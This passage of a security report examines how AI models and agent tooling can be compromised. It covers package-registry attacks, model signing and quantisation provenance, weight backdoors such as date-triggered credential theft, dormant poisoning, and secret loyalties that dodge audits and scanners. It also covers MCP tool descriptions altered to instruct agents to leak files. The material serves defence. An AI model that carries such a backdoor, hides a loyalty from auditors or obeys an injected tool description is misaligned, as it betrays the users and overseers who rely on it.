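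The registry also has to identify the right repository. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm's version of Trusted Publishing relied on a repository's name instead of its permanent ID. If a project gives up its name on GitHub and a stranger registers it, checking the name alone can't distinguish the new repository from the old one. According to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026), more than 1,500 packages, with over 10 million combined downloads, were vulnerable. An attacker would not have needed to steal any credentials. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

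The flaw undermined protection against impersonation, much as VeriSign's mistake had in 2001. Checking the permanent ID would have prevented it, but users could do little about it. AI agents increase the exposure because they often install packages that no person has looked at. Bloom, which sells protection against such attacks, found that agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines. Bloom also says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the vulnerable packages, though Adebayo doesn't report that this package contained malware.

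In May 2026 attackers used Trusted Publishing to release malware in TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript packages. They succeeded even though npm had correctly identified the repository and the publishing job, and nobody had altered that job. Like Trivy, TanStack had another automated job that ran outsiders' proposed code with too many privileges. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* describes how the attackers used that job to plant files in a cache that later jobs reuse. The malicious code then ran in a more trusted job, took the short-lived publishing token from the machine's memory and used it before it expired.

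The resulting packages were signed and had provenance, a checkable record of how they were made, as Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* points out. The malware also stole npm tokens from its victims and used them to publish altered versions of their packages. According to LiteLLM, the wider campaign affected more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, including the official Python package of the AI company Mistral. TanStack could have stopped the attack by using a separate cache for jobs that run strangers' code. Cline also lacked this separation.

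### OpenAI's signing certificates

The TanStack malware reached two OpenAI employees' computers. From there the attackers got into some of the company's internal code repositories and took a limited number of credentials. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that the attackers reached customer data or altered any of its software. But the affected repositories contained the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps, including ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Anyone who obtained one of these certificates could have signed a fake app in OpenAI's name.

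OpenAI replaced the certificates but did not immediately cancel the old one for its Mac apps, because macOS would then have refused to open genuine apps signed with it. The company announced the problem on 13 May and gave users until 12 June to update. Meanwhile, it arranged to block new notarisations of apps signed with the old certificate. Notarisation is an approval from Apple that macOS looks for before opening a downloaded app. Without it, macOS would have blocked a fake app unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI also reviewed past notarisations and found no sign that anyone had misused the certificate.

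As far as OpenAI could tell, none of the guarantees on its own updates failed, but every Mac user still had to update because the company replaced its certificates. If the signing keys had been kept in separate hardware instead of in code repositories, malware that could read those repositories could not have reached the keys.

OpenAI had already begun introducing two defences after an earlier attack on another JavaScript package, Axios. One was software to validate the provenance of new packages, which would probably have accepted TanStack's malicious releases because their provenance was genuine. The other was a minimum age for packages, which gives others time to find problems with a release before computers install it. OpenAI says its new settings would have prevented the download, but the two employees' computers had not received them yet.

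## Signing model weights and recording where they came from

Larch's model is a directory. Most of it is weights, split across several files because they are large. It also contains a settings file and a tokenizer file, which determines how text is split into tokens. The operator could sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that signed files from different versions could then be mixed together. Signing the whole directory as one block of data avoids this, but every small edit to the settings means hashing all the weights again.

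### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a format that signs a list of the files instead. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's directory. It can also hash a very large file in pieces, so that several processors can share the work.
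2. It writes the path and hash of each file into a list called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, then saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file, along with the certificate or public key needed to check them. The model's own files don't change, so the method works for any model format.

To verify the model, Larch's loading program checks the manifest's signature and the signer's identity. It then hashes the files on its own disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends verifying the model right after download and ideally again just before loading it into memory, because someone could change the files in between.

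Suppose the directory contains four weight files, the settings and the tokenizer, and an intruder on the storage server replaces the third weight file. The manifest lists a hash for that file starting with 7c41, but the loader computes one starting with e09b. The loader rejects the whole model, even though the other five files match. The intruder could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the operator's signature would no longer match the manifest. In a similar test, Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models and then deleted its settings file, and verification failed.

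The intruder could still carry out a rollback attack by restoring a complete older release with its own manifest and signature, so the operator also needs version numbers and expiry dates like those in TUF.

### Certificates that last for minutes

OMS works with ordinary long-lived keys, but Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends certificates that are valid just long enough to sign one model. The person or automated job signing the model first logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity. After signing, the signing program records the event in a public transparency log. Users can still verify the model years later because the log entry shows that it was signed while the certificate was valid.

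Long-lived signing keys take more work to manage. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu et al., 2024) lists ways signing can fail without an attacker: keys expire, owners revoke them, publishers forget to post the public key, and users can't find it. A stolen key is worse, because the thief can keep signing until someone notices and users stop trusting the key.

Short-lived certificates remove the risk of a leaked signing key, but an attacker who takes over the account or the release job can request a new certificate. In the SolarWinds attack, which CoSAI cites as an example of what can happen when a signing key leaks, the intruders didn't need the key. They altered the program before it was signed, so a ten-minute certificate would not have stopped them.

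Some operators will still have good reasons to keep a long-lived key, such as wanting to sign on a disconnected machine or to avoid announcing each new model in a public log. OMS supports private installations of Sigstore and keys held in separate hardware.

### A valid signature from the wrong person

Anyone with an account can get a Sigstore certificate, so a valid signature offers little protection unless the user checks who signed. Suppose Larch's operator signs as release@larch.example, an identity that Google vouches for. An attacker alters the model, signs it as larch-release@mail.example through GitHub, and puts it on the download server. The attacker controls that account, so the certificate is genuine. Every hash matches the manifest, the signature is valid, and the log contains the entry, so a loader that only looked for a valid signature would accept the model.

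Sigstore's signing tool therefore requires users to state which identity and provider they expect. According to *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), verification has no sensible default settings. In the example, the loader expects release@larch.example from Google, finds a different name and provider, and rejects the model. The loader needs to check the provider as well as the name because a name is only as reliable as the provider that verified it.

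Users also have to learn the signer's correct identity from a source that the attacker doesn't control. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download the company's certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A new customer's check would then succeed, though a customer who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change. CoSAI is therefore too optimistic in saying that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model.

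### Signatures and provenance

NVIDIA illustrates its catalogue's "Signed" badge with Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. The signature is good evidence that NVIDIA published those files, but it doesn't show what data Meta used or whether anyone changed the weights between Meta's training run and NVIDIA's catalogue. Those questions concern provenance. CoSAI describes a provenance claim as a signed statement that a certain process made the model from certain inputs.

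The signature on such a statement proves who made it, but the statement could still be false. Under CoSAI's approach, users who discover a false claim can stop trusting the identity that signed it. CoSAI also recommends signing as early as possible, because a claim made only at publication can't be used to detect whether an insider altered the weights after training.

Suppose Larch's operator fine-tunes (further trains) an openly available model on its users' conversations. Several kinds of record could accompany the fine-tuned model.

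| Record | What it would contain | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| OMS manifest | The hash of every finished file | How the operator made them |
| SLSA provenance | Hashes of the base model, the conversations and the training code, plus the settings and the service that ran the job | Whether any of those inputs were harmful |
| AI bill of materials | Names, versions and licences of the base model, datasets and software | Whether the training job really used them |

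The first two can share a container called an in-toto statement. Its subject lists files and their hashes, and its predicate holds the signer's claims about them. For the fine-tuned model, the subject would list the new weights and their accompanying files, and the predicate could record that a particular job made them from a particular base model. The signature covers both parts, so nobody can move the claim to a different set of weights.

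SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out what a provenance record should contain and grades the system that produces it. At build level 1, a record exists, but an engineer could have written it by hand. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps that developers control. This would prevent an engineer from training on a different dataset while the record names the approved one. Isolation would also rule out the kind of shared cache that attackers used against TanStack.

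A bill of materials is more useful after something has gone wrong. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, the operator can search its bills of materials to find every model that used the dataset. CycloneDX and SPDX, two established formats for listing software components, now cover AI models. A bill of materials in either format can serve as evidence only if someone reliable has signed it.

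OMS records little provenance so far. Maruseac and colleagues say it will later support a section for extra information, such as training data and hardware. A separate Sigstore project produces SLSA provenance for models, but only for jobs that run on GitHub's automation service or Google's cloud. An operator with its own training cluster would have to build an equivalent.

A reproducible build would let outsiders check a model's provenance, as it can for some programs. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, note that this is difficult because training involves randomness and depends on the hardware. The check is also expensive and requires access to the training data, so in practice users of a fine-tuned model would have to trust the operator's account of its provenance.

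### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and calls itself the first major model hub to do so. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, has also integrated OMS. Judging by their published descriptions, both are at the first of CoSAI's three stages, in which a publisher signs the files. In the second stage, the publisher links the signatures of base models and the models derived from them. In the third, it attaches records that a company's software can check automatically against the company's rules.

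There is no good recent count of how many public models are signed. The best evidence is from 2024, before OMS existed, when Schorlemmer and colleagues examined Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, along with three software registries. Only 20.2% of the signatures they found on Hugging Face were sound, compared with 50.2% on PyPI and 68.5% on Maven, a registry for Java. These percentages cover only existing signatures, so the share of models with a sound signature must have been lower still. Signatures on Hugging Face also covered individual changes to a repository rather than the finished model, so a repository could contain both signed and unsigned changes.

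The same study suggests that signing requirements and dedicated tools would raise these numbers. Maven requires signatures, and nearly all of its packages had one. On DockerHub, where a dedicated tool handles the signing, every signature was sound. Well-publicised attacks had no measurable effect on whether people signed. If model publishers behave like software publishers, a signing requirement from Hugging Face would increase signing more than another well-publicised attack would.

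### The cost of hashing large models

Verifying a signature takes a fraction of a second, but hashing the weights can take minutes. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, to hash GPT2-XL, an old 8.6 GB model with 1.6 billion weights. At that rate, hashing a 100 GB model would take about five minutes.

Most of the delay arises because an ordinary hash function must process a file in order, since each step depends on the one before. Sentry uses a Merkle tree, as transparency logs do. It splits the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, about a million for GPT2-XL, and hashes many at once on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs the model anyway. Gan and Ghodsi's best version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. The largest gain was for the hash function SHA3. The gain for SHA-256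 was at most about 30-fold on their main test machine, because ordinary processors have special instructions for it.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the advantage over current practice. The ordinary processor had 64 cores but hashed the data in sequence, while OMS can split large files across many cores. GPT2-XL is also tiny by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would handle a model spread over dozens of GPUs.

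Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, propose a similar system for models above 100 GB. They estimate that an ordinary processor takes several minutes to hash 100 GB and that a GPU could do it in seconds. This doesn't entirely agree with their estimate that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each takes 50 to 100 hours, which is only 18 to 36 seconds per model. At several minutes per 100 GB, it would take well over 100 hours. Copying 100 GB of weights to the GPU would also add about three seconds at the 32 GB per second they give for a current connection.

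Speed matters most to an operator that starts new servers whenever demand rises, since each server would have to hash the model before answering requests. A five-minute check per release is practical even at Cursor's pace of one release every five hours. Hashing on the GPU also improves security. If the main processor checks the weights and then copies them to the GPU, an attacker with access to the machine could alter them after the check. Checking the weights on the GPU, where they will run, leaves less time for this.

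### When someone compresses the model after signing

Many people who run an open model on their own computer use a quantised copy rather than the files its developer signed. In a quantised copy, each weight takes up about 4 bits instead of 16. Volunteers and small groups make many of these copies, and Hugging Face (2026) reports that such intermediaries now steer a meaningful share of what typical users can run. Quantising changes every hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't show that the copy came from the original weights without tampering.

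Outsiders could check whether a quantised model came from the stated original by quantising the original themselves and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether this was possible in practice. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the format used by the popular program llama.cpp, and kept the 198 that contained model weights. They searched each one for the original weights, the version of the quantising tool, any calibration file, and details of the computer and compiler settings. A calibration file records which weights matter most, so that the tool can preserve those more precisely.

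None of the 198 repositories supplied all four. The original weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148, but none fully recorded the computer and compiler settings. GGUF has no field for those settings, so a score of zero was almost inevitable. The score shows how little publishers disclose, but Liu and Tsai say it doesn't mean the files are impossible to reproduce.

They therefore tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. Using only the published description, they matched one file. Adding the publisher's exact recipe and a compiler setting that affects rounding brought the total to seven on a standard PC processor and five on an Apple one. The recipe, which can be read from the file itself, is needed because a file labelled as 4-bit may store some parts of the model more precisely.

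A quantisation tool divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a scale for each. With a scale of 0.02, for example, it stores a weight of 0.137 as the whole number 7, which the model later reads as 7 × 0.02, or 0.14. To find the best scale, the tool does many multiplications, each followed by an addition. Some computers round only after the addition, while others round after both steps. Suppose both keep two significant digits and calculate 1.3 × 1.3 + 0.055. The first gets 1.745 and rounds it to 1.7. The second rounds 1.69 to 1.7, adds 0.055 to get 1.755, and rounds that to 1.8. A rounding difference like this can make the tool choose a different scale, which changes the stored numbers.

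Liu and Tsai quantised the same model on an Apple computer and a Linux PC, and the results differed in three of the four formats they tried. When they made both machines round after each step, the results matched in all four. In the one model they tested, rounding this way raised a standard measure of prediction error by 0.06%, which was within the margin of error.

They tried to reproduce the calibration file from the same text and tool version, but none of its 186 sets of values came out identical. Using their file instead of the published one changed 141 of the quantised model's 335 tensors (blocks of weights). Publishers therefore have to supply the exact calibration file and its hash.

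### Whether a near match is good enough

A verifier who accepts copies that differ slightly from their own may also accept tampered ones. In one 4-bit model, ordinary differences between computers changed about 0.2% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts, while crude tampering moved each altered weight about 20 times as far. Statistical tests could tell the two apart when there was enough tampering. But a verifier who didn't know which computer had made the copy would have to tolerate so much variation that an attacker could hide about two million small edits among 1.1 billion weights.

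A more careful attacker needs to change far fewer weights. Liu and Tsai made small changes to the numbers that represent a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their tests detected the changes. The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried, which is enough to show that a near match to the original doesn't prove a copy is free of tampering.

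Rebuilding only a random sample of the model is no better at catching small edits. If an attacker has changed m of a model's N blocks, a verifier who rebuilds k random blocks has a chance of about 1 − e^(−km/N) of finding a changed one. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. For a 95% chance of finding a changed block, the verifier must rebuild about 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the model, if the attacker changed 100, and 95% of the model if the attacker changed only one.

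### Closing the gap

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a manifest of all the inputs, including the hash of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file and the compiler settings. Independent volunteers would repeat the quantisation and record in a transparency log whether their result matched. Ordinary users would only have to check the log. SLSA provenance can already record this information but doesn't require it. The proposed change to llama.cpp that would make rounding consistent was still awaiting approval in September 2026.

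The scheme depends on at least one honest volunteer repeating the work for each file, and on developers publishing their full-size weights. One of the eight files, made with an older version of llama.cpp, didn't match on any computer Liu and Tsai tried. They didn't test the quantising methods that run on GPUs, which may not give repeatable results. For those, they suggest special hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs.

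Other changes to a model raise the same problem. Before quantising, someone usually has to convert the developer's files to GGUF. Liu and Tsai reproduced that step exactly for the one repository they tested. A newer version of the converter produced the same weights but different metadata, so a hash of the whole file would not have matched. Merging combines the weights of several models. For instance, if a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in another, averaging them gives 0.4, and neither developer's signature covers the merged model. A useful record would need the hashes of both models, the proportions and the version of the merging tool. Spoczynski and Melara count merging among the relationships that current signing systems can't verify efficiently.

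Larch's operator has an easier solution because it trains, quantises and runs the model itself. It can sign the quantised files as the last step before release and have its servers accept only those files. Developers of open models could also publish and sign their own quantised versions, and CoSAI already says that producers must sign every derived model. Users would then have to trust only the developer. But if the original weights are malicious, even a faithful, reproducible conversion will produce a malicious copy.

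## Weights that are correctly signed and still malicious

A poisoned model can have a valid signature, matching hashes and a complete provenance record. The argument is short.

1. A signature covers only a file's bits.
2. Nobody can reliably work out from a model's bits how it will behave on every input.
3. Therefore, if someone poisons a model before the operator signs it, every signature check will succeed and the model will still be malicious.

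Signature checks are worth having even though, by design, they verify only a model's bits and not its behavior. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues that swapping a deployed model for a malicious one could be much easier than poisoning its training data. Forethought suspects that leading AI companies can't yet reliably prevent such a swap. Checking signatures would stop it, unless the attacker could also sign the replacement.

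Signing a model doesn't protect against a backdoor inserted beforehand, and the backdoor can be a very small edit. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights in Phi-2, a small open model, in under six minutes. A trigger then made the model produce a fixed marker word. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position Tanveer checked. Comparing the altered model's hash with the original's would reveal the edit immediately, but an operator who received only the altered model could sign it without noticing the change.

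Provenance records weaken the argument but don't refute it. Larch's records would list the base model, the conversations and the training code, so any poison must have entered through one of those or through the people and machines that handled them. In a separate essay, Banerjee suggests that the operator could also run a tamper-proof copy of all the training data through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, since a trigger in the data would set off the backdoor. This would be expensive, and the operator might need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

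It would also fail if the trigger wasn't in the data. In an experiment Banerjee describes, researchers trained a model to behave like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator of the first. Banerjee and Aarne cite another attack, Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack. And if another company trained the base model and kept its data private, Larch's records won't cover that data. Investigators can therefore use provenance to decide where to look, but not to rule out that a model is malicious.

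### Sabotage, bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A sabotaged Larch update might fail on difficult bugs that the old version could fix. Benchmarks would usually reveal this, although Banerjee warns that some sabotage could harm real work without lowering benchmark scores.

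The crudest form of subversion is systematic bias. Larch might recommend one country's cloud services for every project, and testers could expose this by asking enough questions about cloud services. A triggered backdoor is harder to find. Larch might write secure login code except in projects that mention a particular defence contractor, and testers who never used that name would see nothing wrong.

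A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person, company or government, known as its principal. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a sophisticated form in which the model needs no trigger and chooses when and how to act. For example, Larch might weaken a ministry's code and later tamper with the tests for its own successor. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the skill to scheme like this but may soon acquire it.

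Attackers who use triggers face a trade-off. Banerjee doubts that testing would miss a backdoor that activated in all American code. One triggered by an obscure variable name is easier to hide but affects only code containing that name. An attacker who has already broken into a target's network can get around this limit by planting the name there.

### What an update offers an attacker

A poisoned Larch update reaches every user at once, because they all depend on the same model and already trust its operator. Someone who publishes their own malicious model first has to persuade people to use it. The damage can also outlast the update, because restoring the old weights would not repair the code that Larch had already written. In a hypothetical attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe, nine months pass before anyone discovers the poisoning, and companies then have to rewrite their software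 because they can't tell which parts are safe.

Operators often judge an update by comparing it with the previous version, as OpenAI does in its A/B tests. This comparison misses any poison that both versions share and any backdoor whose trigger doesn't come up during the trial. A test for large changes may also be more likely to flag an honest retraining than a backdoor. Tanveer trained two copies of GPT-2, another small model, in the same way but with different random seeds, and their predictions differed about 3,800 times as much as the backdoored Phi-2's differed from the original's. That ratio is a rough guide because it involves two different models, and when Tanveer put a backdoor into GPT-2 itself, its predictions changed a lot.

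An attacker can also use a date as the trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave correctly until the system date reached 2026, then to send out the user's credentials alongside the legitimate tool call. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that the backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never showed in the visible reply. An operator testing the agent in 2025 with the real date would not have detected the backdoor, but monitoring the agent's tool calls at runtime did catch the theft.

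### Poison that later training activates

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies models that behave safely until somebody fine-tunes them on harmless data. The attacker simulates this fine-tuning while training the model, rewarding it for behaving safely beforehand and harmfully after a few steps. Randomly changing the weights during training helps the attack work whatever data the user later chooses.

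The team hid three harmful behaviours in each of four agents. Two of the agents work from text and two from screenshots. The team then fine-tuned the agents on ordinary tasks, with and without a defence they call Lookahead. The table gives the share of test cases in which each agent took the harmful action.

| Poisoned agent | On release | After harmless fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with Lookahead |
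|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 1.0% | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Granite-4.2-8B (text) | 0.3% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (screenshots) | 10.5% | 81.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (screenshots) | 9.6% | 87.9% | 0.0% |

The harmful behaviour also appeared in situations the attacker hadn't trained for. On a separate benchmark, harmful actions by the Qwen3-4B agent rose from 27% to 89%. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even without an attack, but that explains only a little of the effect. In a related test of chat models, fine-tuning on maths problems raised harmful responses from 0.5% to 9.5% in a clean model and from 0% to 61.5% in a poisoned one.

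Lookahead starts with 50 harmful requests, the released model's own safe responses to them, and a harmless version of each request. Before each training step, it tries the step on a temporary copy of the model and adds a penalty if the safe response has become less likely on the harmful request or more likely on the harmless one. Mixing the 50 examples into the training data also suppressed the poison in the chat model, but that model then refused 44% of harmless requests in a standard test, compared with 2% under Lookahead. The main experiments didn't include an attacker who designed the poison to survive Lookahead, and the largest model tested had about 8 billion weights.

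Larch's operator fine-tunes an open model on its users' conversations, which is the step this attack depends on. Fine-tuning could produce a malicious Larch even if the base model's signature is valid, the conversations are harmless and nobody has tampered with the training job. The operator therefore has to run its safety tests after every round of its own training, as well as when the base model arrives.

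### How well detectors work

The second premise of the argument depends on how much inspectors can learn from a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on backdoored models tending to memorise their poisoned training examples. It prompts the model to leak fragments of that data, then tests each fragment as a possible trigger. Signs of a trigger include unusual attention to the fragment and a sudden narrowing of the model's output to one likely response. The fragment doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor.

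*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. It subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token, and compares the results with those from a few clean fine-tuned models. For a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Tanveer's scanner combines several kinds of evidence and can work without a trusted copy.

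| Detector | Result on poisoned models | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, as Khilar reports it | Detected 36 of 41 | None |
| Khilar's method | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Tanveer's scanner | Called 4 of 5 backdoored and 1 suspicious | Called all 17 suspicious |

Tanveer's scanner might help an investigator who already suspects a model, but it couldn't be used to choose which updates to release, because it never cleared one. The other two did much better against backdoors whose makers weren't trying to evade them. When Khilar trained eight models to keep the telltale pattern weak, the method found none of the triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time. Khilar's models also had at most about half a billion weights. Khilar cites a different method, for spotting poisoned add-ons to models, that scored perfectly at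 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5.

Some triggers contain no fixed phrase for a scanner to find. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as a trigger, and BAIT, a published scanner, missed it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Only 1 of 512 random outputs was related to the trigger, which leaves little evidence for a scanner that relies on models leaking their triggers.

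Suppose there is a 1% chance that a supplier's model contains a backdoor of the kind in Microsoft's tests. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 backdoored models and raises no false alarms, a clean scan reduces that chance to about 0.12%. If the supplier chose a trigger that the scanner can't detect, a clean scan is not evidence that the model is free of backdoors.

Better detectors may not close this gap completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) showed how to use digital signatures to hide a backdoor. The model misbehaves only when the input contains a valid signature, so someone who can only query the model would have to forge one to find a trigger. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved that some networks can hide a backdoor even from an inspector with all the weights and unlimited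 computing power. The proof covers networks with a fixed, random first layer. The backdoor lets its maker find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, which is very different from making a coding assistant write insecure code.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers can't achieve such secrecy if they work only through the labels on training examples. If those examples can teach a model when to misbehave, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. This argument is mildly reassuring about outsiders who can only contribute data, but it doesn't cover an insider who edits the weights directly. A defender who doesn't yet suspect a backdoor is also unlikely to have examples of its trigger.

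### How worrying secret loyalties are

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that researchers have neglected this danger. It mentions a deployed model, xAI's Grok 4, that consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended, so the case shows only that a preference for one person's views can reach users.

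In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage political violence or sabotage that would help a certain politician, but only when the user already held suitably extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of such conversations, and in at most 2.5% of those where the user's views didn't fit. Auditors tried five kinds of questioning and never exposed the loyalty, even when they knew what activated it. Once they knew the politician's name, their best technique exposed it 17% of the time.

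These results count against Forethought's guess from four months earlier that tests of a model's outputs could probably catch a secret loyalty today. A loyalty that operated all the time would give testers more to notice, but it would also be harder to create. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* suggests that teaching a model to pursue someone's interests could take far more poisoned data than teaching it to respond to a simple trigger.

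Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that defenders have structural advantages. Human sleeper agents can plan silently and pass messages through channels nobody watches, whereas an operator can copy a model, put it through the same situation thousands of times and record everything it does. Lamerton and Roger found that an AI monitor reading samples of the training data could pick out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the total, though less precisely than at higher levels. Those conversations openly encouraged violence, however, and a careful attacker would use less obvious examples.

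Defenders can also retrain the model after the attacker has finished. Forethought suggests planting several known triggers and training them out, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's unknown one. But Anthropic has shown that backdoors can survive standard safety training, and if the poison is dormant, retraining could itself activate the harmful behaviour.

Banerjee has also called secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat. The two views are compatible because the advantages help only operators who prepare to use them. Forethought expects that companies will probably keep tamper-proof records of all their training data by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, but doubts they will be ready if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Larch's operator would have to start recording before it suspected anything, because it couldn't reliably reconstruct the data afterwards.

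## Tools and skills that change after approval

Larch's weights stay the same between releases, so the operator can test the exact files its users will get. It can't do this for the bug-tracker search tool, because another company runs the tool and can change it at any time after approval.

### How an agent finds and calls a tool

The search tool runs on an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools to agents. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes the usual sequence, which for Larch would go roughly as follows.

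1. Larch's program asks the server what tools it has.
2. The server sends back a definition of each one. The search tool's definition might give its name as "search_bugs", describe it as finding bug reports that contain a phrase, and specify one piece of text as its input.
3. The program adds the definitions to the text that the model reads. When a user asks whether anyone has reported the login crash, the model chooses search_bugs and writes a request containing "login crash".
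4. The program sends the request to the server, sometimes after asking the user for permission. The server runs the tool's code and returns the matching reports, which the program passes to the model.

The model chooses a tool by its description and never sees the tool's code. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) accepts any text as a description without checking it. The official MCP documentation lists no field for a signature or hash in a tool definition.

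A server can change its list of tools at any time. It should notify agents that have asked for such notices, but a malicious server can choose not to. Agents may also fail to act on a notice, as both Cursor and Claude Code did during a session, according to a user's bug report on Cursor's forum, *MCP*. The protocol version released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also lets a server state how long an agent may reuse a saved copy of the list. An agent with a saved copy keeps reading the old description, while its requests go to whatever code the server is running now.

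### Changes to descriptions, code and linked pages

A rug pull is a malicious change to a tool or skill after users have approved it. The simplest kind changes the tool or skill's description. For example, someone who controls a bug tracker's server could add a sentence telling agents to include in every search the file the user is editing. The model reads that sentence alongside the operator's instructions and may follow it.

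The code can also change while the description stays the same. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a tool called Daily Wallpaper, which a user allows to access the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, its provider alters the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. The version number is still 1.0, so nothing prompts the user to approve the tool again. If a tool runs on the user's computer, an attacker can also deliver new code by hijacking its package.

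Attackers can also exploit skills, which are bundles of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Some skills tell the agent to read a web page, for instance to learn how to install a program. Whoever controls the page can change what the agent does without changing the skill.

### The registry census

MCP has a public registry where anyone can list a server. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) copied all 21,643 entries in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or internet address. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. The comparison also found that 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host but kept their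 registry name.

Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were routine. The main concern is that neither the registry nor an agent can distinguish a routine move from a malicious one, because a company that switches cloud providers leaves the same record as an attacker who takes over the company's listing and redirects it. Agents that have already installed a server get no notice that it has moved.

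The census also can't count changes to the tool descriptions that models read, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. It stores a summary of each server, which *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) notes can be at most 100 characters long. A tool's description could therefore have gained malicious instructions without affecting Kraishan's figures.

The 51.1% figure also overstates how much the registry changes because it excludes servers with only one version. The servers that changed make up 21% of the whole registry. Bharti followed the registry for 89 days in the spring and summer of 2026 and found that about three-quarters of servers never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers changed something in their entry and 3.3% changed their description.

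Kraishan separately scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for patterns that suggest security weaknesses. A manual check of 294 findings confirmed 165, a precision of 0.56. Precision was 0.93 for unpinned packages but only 0.17 for code that lets outsiders run commands. The scanner's errors don't affect the counts of changed servers, which came from comparing registry entries.

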